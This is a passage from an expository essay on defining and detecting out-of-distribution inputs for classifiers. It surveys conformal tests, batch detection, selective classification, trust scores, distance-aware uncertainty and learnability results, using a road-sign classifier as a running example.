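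Vovk shows, as does Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), that without further assumptions no useful form of the guarantee can hold for every individual input. Both results concern methods that return a set of possible labels. Vovk shows that if such a method must include the correct label with 95% probability at every input, whatever the distribution, then it must include each label with at least 95% probability at almost any input that has probability zero by itself. For a classifier with 41 categories, the average set at such an input would contain at least about 39 labels.

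To see why, suppose y is a wrong label for a photograph x. We can change the distribution only in a region around x so small that the sample almost certainly misses it, and make y the correct label there. The method must now include y among its labels for x with 95% probability. But the sample is almost always the same as before the change, so the method must have included y about as often under the original distribution.

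The same reasoning applies to the outlier test. Suppose the engineer requires a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for each valid input separately, whatever the true distribution. Cow photographs might be valid inputs that are too rare to have appeared in the sample, so the test can reject a cow photograph at most 5% of the time, which is no better than a random score.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a weaker requirement, that the error rate be at most α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall error rate to αδ. Even if all the errors fell in one subgroup of size δ, its error rate would be only α. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the overall rate would have to be 0.5%. When the task is to predict a number, Barber and colleagues prove that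 no method can do essentially better than this crude approach if the guarantee has to cover every such subgroup.

Barber and colleagues do better by limiting the subgroups, for example to balls, which contain the inputs within some distance of a given point. How much this helps depends on the VC dimension of the family of subgroups, which is d + 1 for balls in d dimensions. If it is at least 2n + 2, the crude approach is again essentially the best possible for guarantees that assume only exchangeability. With a sample of 1,000, this rules out balls in the pixel space of small colour photographs, where d is 3,072. They also give a method that works well if the VC dimension is far below δn/(ln n)². For δ = 10% and 100,000 calibration examples, this limit is about 75, ignoring constants. Balls in a space of ten features might therefore be manageable, but not in the 512-feature space of a ResNet-18.

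Later work mostly looks for compromises. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several, including guarantees for chosen groups, for each label, and for weighted averages over inputs. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an outcome is unusual given the input's features, and controls the false discovery rate instead of the error at each input.

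### Single inputs and batches

The catalogue picture of a clean stop sign can't be detected on its own, but a batch of such pictures can. If one road photograph in ten shows a clean stop sign, the chance that ten photographs drawn independently all do is one in ten billion.

In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of such batch tests on images, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) reduced each image to a short list of numbers, then tested whether the batch and a reference sample had the same distribution. They used batches of 10 to 10,000 images, and the tests worked best overall when the numbers were the outputs of an already trained classifier. They note that their framework cannot decide whether any particular image is in-distribution, and that with only one image the task becomes ordinary anomaly detection.

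Bates and colleagues ran both kinds of test on seven datasets, scoring the inputs with a standard anomaly detector. The batch experiments followed a simulation with batches of ten, where half the inputs in each contaminated batch were outliers. The table shows the average share of outliers or contaminated batches that the tests detected, with the false discovery rate limited to 20% for single inputs and 10% for batches.

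| Dataset | Single outliers caught | Contaminated batches caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98% | 100% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 75% | 100% |
| Credit card fraud | 68% | 98% |
| Digits | 42% | 97% |
| Mammography | 18% | 60% |
| Cover | 1% | 18% |
| ALOI | 0% | 0.1% |

Combining inputs into batches helped a great deal where the score contained some information about the outliers, but it did not help on ALOI, where the score evidently contained almost none.

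Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent. But these p-values share a calibration set, so if it happens to contain too few strange inputs, they are all too small at once. When both sets are large and there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a nominal 5% test for any outliers in the whole collection gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. Bates and colleagues derive corrections for this.

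More recent studies have applied batch tests to very large and very small samples. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, inserted artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from an online retailer. Their best method detected 80.4% of the strong changes with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but it was unreliable when the changes altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels. *LOTTERY* (2026) compares very small batches with a large reference sample and still controls the false-alarm rate exactly. The detector in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) sorts incoming inputs into two groups, so it needs more than one input to start, but a warm-up set of about 20 is enough for most of the outlier datasets tested.

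### Detectors that learn from what they see

The source can change as cameras age and road authorities replace signs, so next year's photographs may not be exchangeable with this year's calibration set. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect in 96 combinations of model and dataset. A detector calibrated on the training data for a 10% false-alarm rate rejected 19.4% of valid test inputs on average.

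One response is to let the detector update itself, but this can lead it to treat valid inputs as outsiders. Some detectors keep a collection of presumed outsiders and regularly add the incoming inputs that look most foreign. If a batch contains no outsiders, the detector adds unusual valid inputs. Similar valid inputs then look more foreign, so the detector adds more of them.

Balachandran found that the share of mistakes among new additions was close to a + bρ, where ρ is the share of mistakes already in the collection. ρ settles at a/(1 − b), where the two shares are equal. With a measured at about 0.05 and b at about 0.945, more than 90% of the supposed outsiders end up being valid inputs. When outsiders were few and arrived in bursts, updating lowered the AUROC by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repetition with fresh random seeds. Judging additions only against a fixed set of valid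 inputs prevented this buildup of mistakes but did not improve the detector's ability to find outsiders.

Updating also faces a limit that no algorithm can remove, because two different situations can produce the same distribution of unlabelled inputs. In Balachandran's first situation, the true distribution has changed, and inputs that used to be among the strangest 10% have become more common. In the second, the true distribution is unchanged, but 5% of incoming inputs are outsiders that look exactly like its strangest 10%.

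In either case, inputs of this strange type make up 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% of the total. If they are all valid, a detector with a false-alarm rate of at most 10% can reject at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of them. It must treat them the same way in the other case, so it catches at most 69% of the outsiders. Someone who knew where the inputs came from could catch them all. This supports the claim that an input's origin is a fact beyond its appearance, but it also means that a detector may be unable to discover that fact.

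### Is there one true distribution?

So far, we have assumed that the engineer's photographs have a single true distribution. Philosophers have long doubted that such a thing exists. In the nineteenth century, John Venn observed that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. The *reference-class problem* is that a probability may differ from one class to the next, and nothing about the thing itself determines which class to use.

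It affects the conformal test directly. Suppose a car photographs a snowy sign in a mountain town. Of the 999 calibration photographs, 30 are at least as strange as this one. Those 30 include 25 of the 40 photographs that show signs in snow, but none of the nine from the same town.

| Reference class | p-value | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All signs | 31/1,000 = 0.031 | reject |
| Signs in snow | 26/41 = 0.63 | accept |
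| Signs in this town | 1/10 = 0.10 | accept |

All three tests have the stated false-alarm rate within their own class, but they can give different results for the photograph. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. A narrower class here would be the town, or even snowy signs in the town, but with only nine photographs the test would accept anything. The narrowest possible class contains only the photograph itself, and the impossibility results show that no useful guarantee exists for it.

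The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti offered a way to do without a true distribution. He regarded probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. On this view, exchangeability is a judgment that the order of the photographs makes no difference to what the engineer expects. In the 1930s, he proved that if someone judges an endless sequence of yes-or-no events to be exchangeable, the probability they assign to any particular sequence of n events with k yeses has the form

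∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

They would believe the same thing if they took the events to be independent draws with an unknown frequency θ and used μ to describe their uncertainty about θ. So they can reason as if there were a true distribution without believing in one. The conformal proof assumes even less, only the symmetry of n + 1 photographs.

This reply preserves the test but somewhat weakens the position. If exchangeability is a judgment, two engineers who know different things can disagree about whether a photograph is in-distribution without either making a mistake. The judgment also doesn't settle which reference class to use. Before looking at the new photograph, an engineer may consider it interchangeable with the other 999. Once she sees the snow, she has a reason to compare it with the 40 snowy ones instead, and the guarantee for all signs doesn't settle whether she should.

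A sincere judgment can also be wrong. Someone might have judged Balachandran's training and test inputs to be exchangeable, but 19.4% of the valid ones would still have set off a 10% alarm. Exchangeability can also hold when the sample is a poor guide to the future. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all the photographs come from summer or all from winter. The photographs are exchangeable, but you couldn't learn what winter would have looked like from a million summer ones.

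Exchangeability is more than a judgment when the engineer draws the photographs at random. If she shuffles last month's photographs and picks 999 of them at random for calibration, they are exchangeable with any other photograph she picks at random from the same month. This is a fact about how she drew them, and it holds whatever she believes and whether or not a true distribution exists. But the classifier will have to label tomorrow's photographs, which she cannot shuffle in with last month's.

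## Third position: what counts is whether the sample settles the label

On the third position, an input is in-distribution if the sample is enough to determine its label, and the engineer should trust the classifier on inputs inside the generalization area. She wants tomorrow's photographs to get the right labels. If they do, she has little reason to care where a photograph came from or how common similar ones are. The catalogue picture of a clean stop sign comes from the wrong source, but the classifier will almost certainly label it correctly as "stop". A dirty speed-limit sign might come from the right source, look like many others in the sample and still get the wrong label.

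### Definitions relative to a classifier

One way to apply this is to ask only whether a given classifier is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls a classifier's generalization area its *scope*. It argues that a safety monitor should reject inputs outside this scope, and that the usual task of detecting out-of-distribution inputs is only a proxy for doing so.

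They argue, in part, that the usual task has no clear boundary. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't show at which step the photographs leave the distribution, but we can tell whether the network labelled each photograph correctly.

They also tested how much a perfect out-of-distribution detector would help. They paired three image collections with 27 sets of outside images, which contained unfamiliar classes, altered photographs or deliberate attacks, and used two networks for each. Since they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a detector that rejects all the outside images and nothing else. Even when the outside images belonged to unfamiliar classes, which the network cannot label correctly, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in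 at least half of the tests. The missed errors were on ordinary test images. With altered photographs and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly.

The 7% depends on how many outside images the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of valid inputs wrong. If half of all inputs belong to unfamiliar classes, a perfect out-of-distribution detector misses 6 of every 106 errors, or about 6%. If only one input in a hundred belongs to an unfamiliar class, it misses about 86%. So on a road where nearly every photograph shows a listed sign, most of the classifier's mistakes would be ones the detector isn't meant to catch.

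Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also accept an input exactly when the deployed classifier labels it correctly. They use this rule to settle a dispute about inputs that have a valid label but an unusual appearance, such as sketches of familiar objects. Some researchers want detectors to reject all such inputs, which makes sense if the classifier always mislabels them, while others want to accept them all, which makes sense if it always labels them correctly. Real classifiers get some right and others wrong, so Averly and Chao would reject only the ones the classifier mislabels.

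In their experiments on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the best detection method depended on the classifier and the type of input. The oldest and simplest method, which rejects an input if the classifier's highest label probability is low, often beat more advanced ones at finding inputs from familiar classes that the classifier had mislabelled. The more accurate a classifier was on unusual-looking inputs, the easier its remaining mistakes on them were to detect.

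This definition counts lucky guesses as in scope, so even a program that picked one of 41 labels at random would have about one in 41 photographs in scope. The engineer also can't check whether a new photograph is in scope without knowing its correct label, and if she knew that, she wouldn't need the classifier. Scope is still a good standard for comparing monitors on labelled data, which is how both groups use it, but for new photographs she needs a test that relies only on the sample.

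### Where all fitting classifiers agree

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives a strict test of this kind. It assumes that one classifier in a given class is always right. The test discards every classifier that mislabels an example in the sample, and those left form the *version space*. If they all give a new input the same label, that label must be correct, because one of them is always right. If they disagree, the program abstains.

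Suppose the engineer wants to label photographs as "day" or "night" by their brightness, and that those above some unknown cut-off are day photographs and the rest are night photographs. She has n labelled photographs. The cut-off must lie between the brightest night photograph and the darkest day photograph, so the sample settles the label of every photograph outside this gap.

On average, the gap holds at most 2/(n + 1) of the probability, or 2% for n = 99. To prove this, we draw n + 1 photographs. The last one falls in the gap left by the others only if it is the closest to the cut-off on its own side. At most two of the n + 1 photographs are the closest on their side, and each photograph is equally likely to be last, so the chance is at most 2/(n + 1).

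This argument applies the leave-one-out reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate to labels instead of kinds. It needs no assumption about the density. However, the 2% is an average. With 99 photographs, there is about a 4% chance that the gap holds more than 5% of the probability.

The example also shows how much this position can differ from the other two. Suppose brightness is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, with the cut-off at 0.5. A photograph with brightness 0.5 is as common as any other and comes from the right source, but the sample doesn't settle its label. A photograph with brightness 0.99 has zero density and cannot have come from this source, yet the sample settles that it is a day photograph.

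El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no method can label more inputs than this without risking an error. Suppose a method labels an input on which two of the remaining candidates disagree. Whichever label it returns, one of those candidates gives the other label, and that candidate fits the sample perfectly and could be the true classifier.

The price of certainty depends on the class. If there are N candidates, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program abstains on at most a share

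(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

of inputs from the true distribution. For 100 candidates, 1,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, this is 7.2%. If the engineer instead picked any candidate that fits the sample and labelled everything, the standard bound on its error rate would be (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n, or about 0.8%. With a million candidates, the standard bound is still only 1.7%, but the bound on abstentions is far above 100%.

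For some classes, the larger bound is close to the truth. Suppose each candidate marks one input as positive and all others as negative. A negative example then rules out only one candidate, so the sample has to eliminate them almost one by one. The cut-off case is much easier because a single photograph can eliminate half the possible cut-offs.

With infinitely many candidates, the program may have to abstain on everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the candidates are all the straight lines in a plane, and the two classes lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. Between any two neighbouring sample points on the same arc, the arc bulges past the straight line that connects them, so some candidate line can cut off a new point there from the rest of its class without mislabelling any of the sample. This is true however many points the engineer collects.

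The size of the undecided region depends on how much of the sample is needed to rule out candidates. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) defines the *version space compression set* as the smallest part of the sample that leaves the same candidates as the whole. In the cut-off example, this set contains the two photographs at the edges of the gap. The symmetry argument works for any class because a point can fall in the region left undecided by the other n points only if it belongs to the compression set of all n + 1 points. If that set has k members on average, the undecided region holds on average at most k/(n + 1) of the probability. On the two arcs, almost every sample point belongs to the set, so the bound is close to 1 and uninformative.

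More typical data can leave a smaller share of inputs undecided. For straight-line classifiers and data from a mixture of bell curves in d dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that k grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^d. With 1,000 points in two dimensions, (ln n)^d is about 48, which would leave about 5% undecided if we ignore constants. But (ln n)^d grows exponentially with d. In ten dimensions it is over 200 million, so the bound is useless for any realistic sample.

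A program can easily check whether the straight-line classifiers that fit the sample agree on a new input, even though there are infinitely many of them. The program adds the input to the sample with one label and checks whether a straight line can still separate the classes, then does the same with the other label. If a line can separate them in both cases, the sample doesn't settle the label, so the program abstains.

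All this assumes that some candidate is perfect. If each of the 99 brightness labels has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that the sample contains at least one error, and a single wrong label far from the cut-off leaves no candidate that fits. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption and aim only to match the best candidate in the class. They show that this is possible in theory while abstaining on a share of inputs that shrinks as the sample grows, if the class and the noise meet certain conditions. But the method requires finding the candidate with the fewest errors on noisy data, which can take too long to compute, so in practice they approximate the method.

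### Inputs from anywhere

Under the agreement rule, if one candidate is always right, a label that all remaining candidates share is correct for any input, whatever its source. Neither of the other two positions provides this guarantee. But the rule may reject nearly everything, including ordinary inputs from the true distribution.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow a few errors so that the program abstains less often. The training examples come from the true distribution P, but the test inputs can be anything, even if an adversary who knows the classifier chose them. The program sees all the test inputs, without labels, before deciding which to reject.

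For example, suppose the positive inputs fill an unknown interval on a line, and all 1,000 training examples are negative. The interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between and beyond the examples, so the agreement rule would abstain on almost every new input. Goldwasser and colleagues instead suggest rejecting a gap only if it contains more than a chosen number of test inputs, and labeling everything else negative. If there are 1,000 test inputs and the limit is 50, the program makes at most 50 errors, because the true interval lies within a single gap. At most 19 gaps can exceed the limit. Rejecting 19 typical gaps would exclude about 2% of P, and rejecting even the 19 widest would exclude only about 9% on average.

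Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which c and h disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining test inputs until no such c exists.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The error guarantee follows from the stopping rule, because if h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the true classifier would qualify as c and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and it rejects few fresh inputs from P because they statistically resemble the training examples.

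For a class with VC dimension d and n examples of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors among the test inputs and the share of rejections among fresh inputs from P are both at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

For intervals (d = 2) and δ = 0.05, this is 21% with 1,000 examples and 2.7% with 100,000. The error shrinks like √(d/n), compared with roughly d/n in ordinary learning, where training and test inputs share a distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can beat the √(d/n) rate in general.

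The theorem does not limit how many test inputs the algorithm rejects, nor should it, since rejecting all of them may be right if they all come from an unfamiliar region. The share of test inputs rejected is at most the share rejected under P plus the total variation distance between P and the test distribution, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any region.

The method needs to examine the test inputs together. If an adversary finds a single photograph that h mislabels, it can submit that photograph a thousand times, and a program that judges photographs one at a time will make the same mistake a thousand times. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a natural case, in which a system is trained on lung scans from before 2019, so its training data contains no cases of COVID-19. Each new scan may look normal by itself, but a cluster of similar scans is suspicious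 if the training data has few like them. Like the batch tests described earlier, the method uses information that no single input contains.

The method requires that an input's correct label be the same in testing as in training, so it does not cover a change in what a sign means. Noisy labels also weaken the guarantee sharply. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee a total rate of errors and rejections much below 10%, the square root of 1%, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method to make up for unbalanced data, and recommend collecting a more diverse sample instead. For example, a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people may reject mostly dark-skinned people.

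*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) instead accepts or rejects the whole test set. Its disagreement-based algorithm trains a classifier and considers all others in the class that differ from it on at most a small share ε′ of the training distribution. If the training succeeded, the true classifier is among them, so the trained classifier can err only on inputs where at least one of them disagrees with it. The algorithm rejects the test set if such inputs make up more than ε/2 of it. Otherwise, it accepts the test set, and the trained classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε with high probability, given enough test inputs.

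In the brightness example, with ε = 5% and ε′ = 1%, the region is a strip around the trained cut-off that holds 2% of the training distribution. A test set from the same distribution would usually pass, because 2% is below the limit of 2.5%. A set of photographs taken at dusk would fail if 30% of them fell in the strip. A set of unusually bright photographs would pass, even if it looked nothing like the training data. The strip's boundaries depend on the training distribution, so the engineer has to know that distribution or estimate it well enough to find them.

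An attacker might also alter an input slightly to move it across the boundary. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) handles some such attacks by requiring agreement at every point within a given distance of the input. If the gap runs from 0.49 to 0.51 and an attacker can change the brightness by up to 0.03, only the labels of photographs darker than 0.46 or brighter than 0.54 are safe from the attack.

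### Chow's rule and the trust score

Most real classifiers have to handle noise, and their users can tolerate some errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener credit early work on this problem to Chow, who in 1957 and 1970 studied when a program should abstain if it knows the underlying probabilities. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a correct one, and t for abstaining. The expected loss from returning the most probable label is 1 minus its probability. *Chow's rule* is therefore to return that label if its probability is at least 1 − t, and to abstain otherwise. If t is 0.2 and a sign has a 70% chance of being a 50-limit and a 30% chance of being an 80-limit, the expected loss from answering "50" is 0.3, so the program should abstain.

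It can be hard to choose a numerical penalty for abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts the model that needs this penalty with one in which the user sets the highest acceptable error rate among the labelled inputs and the program labels as many inputs as it can within that limit.

Chow's rule ignores how common an input is, so it accepts a rare sign with an obvious label and rejects a common sign that nobody can read. But the rule requires the true label probabilities, and a classifier's stated confidence is a poor substitute. With stated confidence and t = 0.2, the rule would accept the decorative board that one system labelled "direction" with 89% confidence.

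The *trust score*, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed, ignores the classifier's confidence and uses the training examples directly:

1. In each class, discard a chosen fraction of the examples with the lowest estimated density, since they may be outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
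3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the distance from step 3 by the distance from step 2.

A high score means that the input is much closer to the predicted class than to any other.

Suppose two features describe each photograph. The 50-limit signs lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (5, 3), and the 80-limit signs at (5, 6), (6, 6), (5, 7) and (6, 7). The engineer discards up to a fifth of each class, which removes the stray point at (5, 3). The table gives the scores for three new photographs.

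| New photograph | Distance to nearest "50" | Distance to nearest "80" | Score if labelled "50" | Score if labelled "80" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| (3, 3.5) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (5, 106) | 105.1 | 99.0 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

If the classifier labels the photograph at (5, 4) as "50", the low score is a warning. Without step 1, the stray example would be only 1 away, and the score would be 2 instead of 0.4. The other two photographs both score about 1, although one lies halfway between the classes and the other is far from both. The engineer should distrust both labels, but she can't tell from the score which problem she has.

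Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a large enough sample, a score well above 1 means that the classifier agrees with the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which always returns the most probable label, and a score well below 1 means that it disagrees. Their main assumption is that an input clearly closer to the dense region of one class is more likely to belong to that class. Agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier does not guarantee a correct label. If a blurred sign has a 60% chance of being a 50-limit, the Bayes-optimal classifier answers "50" and is wrong 40% of the time.

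In experiments by Jiang and colleagues on five small benchmark datasets, the trust score identified correct and incorrect labels more reliably than the classifiers' own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifiers became more accurate. On images, the score brought little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, as essentially negative. They measured distances between the network's learned features instead of between pixels, but these distances were evidently still not informative enough.

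Later methods have split its task into parts. In *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) use the data near a new input to calculate the probability that the sample does not represent it and the probability that its neighbours' labels are too mixed to be reliable. They combine the two into a measure of distrust. This would separate the photograph at (5, 106) from the one at (3, 3.5). For image classifiers, Averly and Chao's comparison suggests that the network's highest label probability is still a strong choice for finding mistakes on familiar classes.

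### Distance awareness

Another approach changes the network so that its confidence falls as inputs get farther from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a model *distance aware* if some measure of its uncertainty, u(x), rises steadily with the distance between the input x and the training data.

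They justify this with a worst-case argument. The training data provide information about labels only within a certain domain. Outside it, nature could choose any labels, including those that make the model look worst. With two labels, a model that gives them 90% and 10% has a squared error of 0.02 if the first is correct and 1.62 if the second is. A model that gives each 50% has an error of 0.5 either way, which is the lowest possible worst case. The best strategy is therefore to trust the model inside the domain and give all labels equal probability outside it. If it is uncertain whether x lies inside, the model should mix the two:

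p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x inside) + (1/K) · P(x outside),

where K is the number of labels. Suppose a network with 41 labels gives "direction" a probability of 89%, but there is only a 30% chance that the image lies inside the domain. The mixture lowers the probability to about 28%, so Chow's rule with t = 0.2 would now lead the program to abstain.

An ordinary network's confidence depends instead on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, so an input far from all the training data can get a very confident label if it is also far from the boundary. Liu and colleagues limit how much the network's layers can stretch or shrink distances between inputs, and they replace its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. On image classification and on questions to a conversational system,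 their method was competitive with a group of separately trained networks and better than other single-network methods.

Their formal definition is less convincing than the method. It measures an input's distance from the training data as the average squared distance to all training examples, which is smallest at their mean. If half the photographs have brightness values spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and half between 0.6 and 1, the mean is 0.5, in the empty gap. Taken literally, the definition requires the model to be most certain there. The Gaussian process avoids this because it depends mainly on nearby examples.

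Distance awareness also conflicts with the agreement rule. For the photograph with a brightness of 0.99, all remaining cut-offs give the label "day", but a distance-aware model becomes less certain because no training photograph was that bright. The agreement rule assumes that one cut-off is correct for every possible brightness, whereas Liu and colleagues assume nothing about labels outside the domain.

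### Three objections

The most serious objection is that a sample settles nothing by itself. The same 99 photographs leave only a narrow gap undecided if the candidates are limited to cut-offs, but they leave every new photograph undecided if the candidates include every possible way of assigning labels. Large neural networks are close to the second case because they can usually fit a training set even after a photograph with an arbitrary label is added. Requiring all networks that fit the sample to agree would therefore settle almost nothing. Engineers can instead train several networks and check whether they agree, but networks with similar architectures and training data can make the same mistake.

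A class that is too small is more dangerous, because the guarantee then fails without warning. Suppose glare makes some night photographs as bright as the brightest day ones, so no single cut-off is correct. If these make up 2% of all photographs, a sample of 99 has about a 14% chance of containing none. The remaining cut-offs would then agree on the wrong label, "day", for all of them.

The other positions need assumptions too. Density estimates depend on smoothness, and conformal tests depend on exchangeability. But the third position's assumption is stronger, because it concerns the correct labels of inputs that may never have occurred, and data from the true distribution cannot confirm it.

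Another objection is that a region can look settled because the sample lacks a whole class. If the engineer has no photographs of 80-limit signs, every classifier that uses only the labels in her sample might agree that an 80-limit sign is a 50-limit sign. The trust score would probably also be high, since no other class in the sample looks similar.

The engineer could add candidates that assign the missing label to unfamiliar regions. The labels there would become undecided, as in the interval example, where all the training examples were negative. She can also apply Good–Turing to labels instead of kinds. If exactly one label appears only once among her 1,000 photographs, the estimated chance that the next photograph has an unseen label is 0.1%. Neither remedy works for the decorative board, which has no correct label. The agreement theorems assume that every input has a correct label,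 so she needs a separate way to check whether an image belongs to the problem space.

Finally, the third position excludes valid inputs whose labels are ambiguous. If rain has blurred a speed-limit sign in a photograph so badly that it could be a 50 or an 80, the program should abstain. But it seems odd to call the photograph out-of-distribution when the sign is real, the right camera took the picture, and the sample may contain dozens like it.

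The label would also mislead the engineer about what to do next. More labelled photographs near the cut-off will probably settle how to classify a photograph in the gap between day and night, but she needs a better camera or a second look from closer up to classify the blurred sign.

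## Can membership be learned from in-distribution data alone?

Whichever position she adopts, the engineer usually has to build her detector from valid photographs alone, because she has no representative collection of everything it should reject. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether this can work even in principle, extending results they first published in 2022. They define membership by source, as the second position does. A program receives draws from the true distribution P and must choose a rule that accepts or rejects new inputs. A share a of the new inputs then comes from an outside distribution Q, of which the program has seen nothing. The rule's error is

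(1 − a) × (false-alarm rate) + a × (share of outsiders accepted).

Fang and colleagues call detection *learnable* for a collection of pairs (P, Q) if some program's expected error approaches the lowest error that any rule in its class can achieve, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection. The collection represents the engineer's assumptions about valid inputs and outsiders.

She has to assume something, because P and Q may overlap. Suppose clean stop signs make up 10% of road photographs and 50% of catalogue pictures, and look the same in both. If a is 10%, accepting them adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% to the error, while rejecting them adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The best rule accepts them and still has an error of at least 5%. If a is 30%, accepting them adds 15% and rejecting them adds 7%, so the best rule rejects them. The best rule changes at a = 1/6, and a sample from P contains no information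 about a. Fang and colleagues use this kind of conflict to prove that detection is not learnable for the collection of all pairs, unless the class of rules is trivial.

Using AUROC instead of the error does not help, even though AUROC does not depend on a. Suppose half of all valid signs are clean and half are dirty, and the outsiders look either all clean or all dirty. If the outsiders look clean, ranking dirty signs as more typical gives an AUROC of 0.75 and the opposite ranking gives 0.25. If they look dirty, the values are reversed. Without data on outsiders, no program can determine which ranking to use.

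### Two kinds of guarantee

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) therefore focus on pairs whose supports are disjoint, so that a perfect rule exists. They distinguish two kinds of learning. In *uniform* learning, the engineer knows in advance how many examples are enough to reach a given accuracy for any pair. In *non-uniform* learning, the program eventually has enough examples and stops, but nobody can put an upper bound on that number in advance.

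A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. The valid inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to k except one, all equally likely, and the only outsider is the missing number. A program that accepts only numbers it has seen never accepts the outsider. After 1,000 draws, it will still reject about 37% of valid inputs if k is 1,001, and about 99.9% if k is a million. No sample size is enough for every k, but the program can test its rule on fresh draws and stop sampling once it rejects few of them.

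*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) questions whether non-uniform guarantees are useful at all, since only uniform learning lets people work out how much data they need. The objection is weaker against Garov and Chaudhuri's version, in which the program must detect when it has enough data. An engineer using it can't work out in advance how much data she will need, but she will know when to stop collecting.

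### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs with disjoint supports, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no program can do well on all of them. In their starting situation, valid inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the alternative, a tiny interval around some point y contains no valid inputs, its small share of the probability sits at the point 3 instead, and every outsider equals y. The proof then runs as follows:

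1. If the interval is small enough, the sample is almost certainly the same in both situations, so the program returns the same rule.
2. Suppose the program's expected error is at most λ in every situation. In the alternative, accepting y means accepting all outsiders, which costs at least a. The program can therefore accept y with probability at most λ/a.
3. This holds for every y between 0 and 1. In the starting situation, the program therefore accepts at most a share λ/a of valid inputs on average.
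4. The resulting false alarms contribute at least (1 − a)(1 − λ/a) to the error, which cannot exceed λ. Rearranging gives λ ≥ a(1 − a).

If 10% of inputs are outsiders, there is always a situation in which the expected error is at least about 9%. More data does not help, because the interval can always be made narrower. Vovk's result about individual inputs also relies on changing the distribution where the sample almost certainly has no points.

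Counting both kinds of error in the alternative situation strengthens the bound slightly. If the program accepts a share v of the points between 0 and 1 on average, its error, averaged over all positions of y, is about (1 − a)(1 − v) + av, which is never below the smaller of a and 1 − a. The engineer could match that minimum without any data by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

The proof also disproves a conjecture from Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper that detection is learnable if the class of rules is simple enough for ordinary learning and contains, for each pair, a rule that nearly minimizes both kinds of error at once. The proof requires only rules that each reject a single point and accept all others. This class has a VC dimension of 1, and for every situation it contains a rule that makes no errors.

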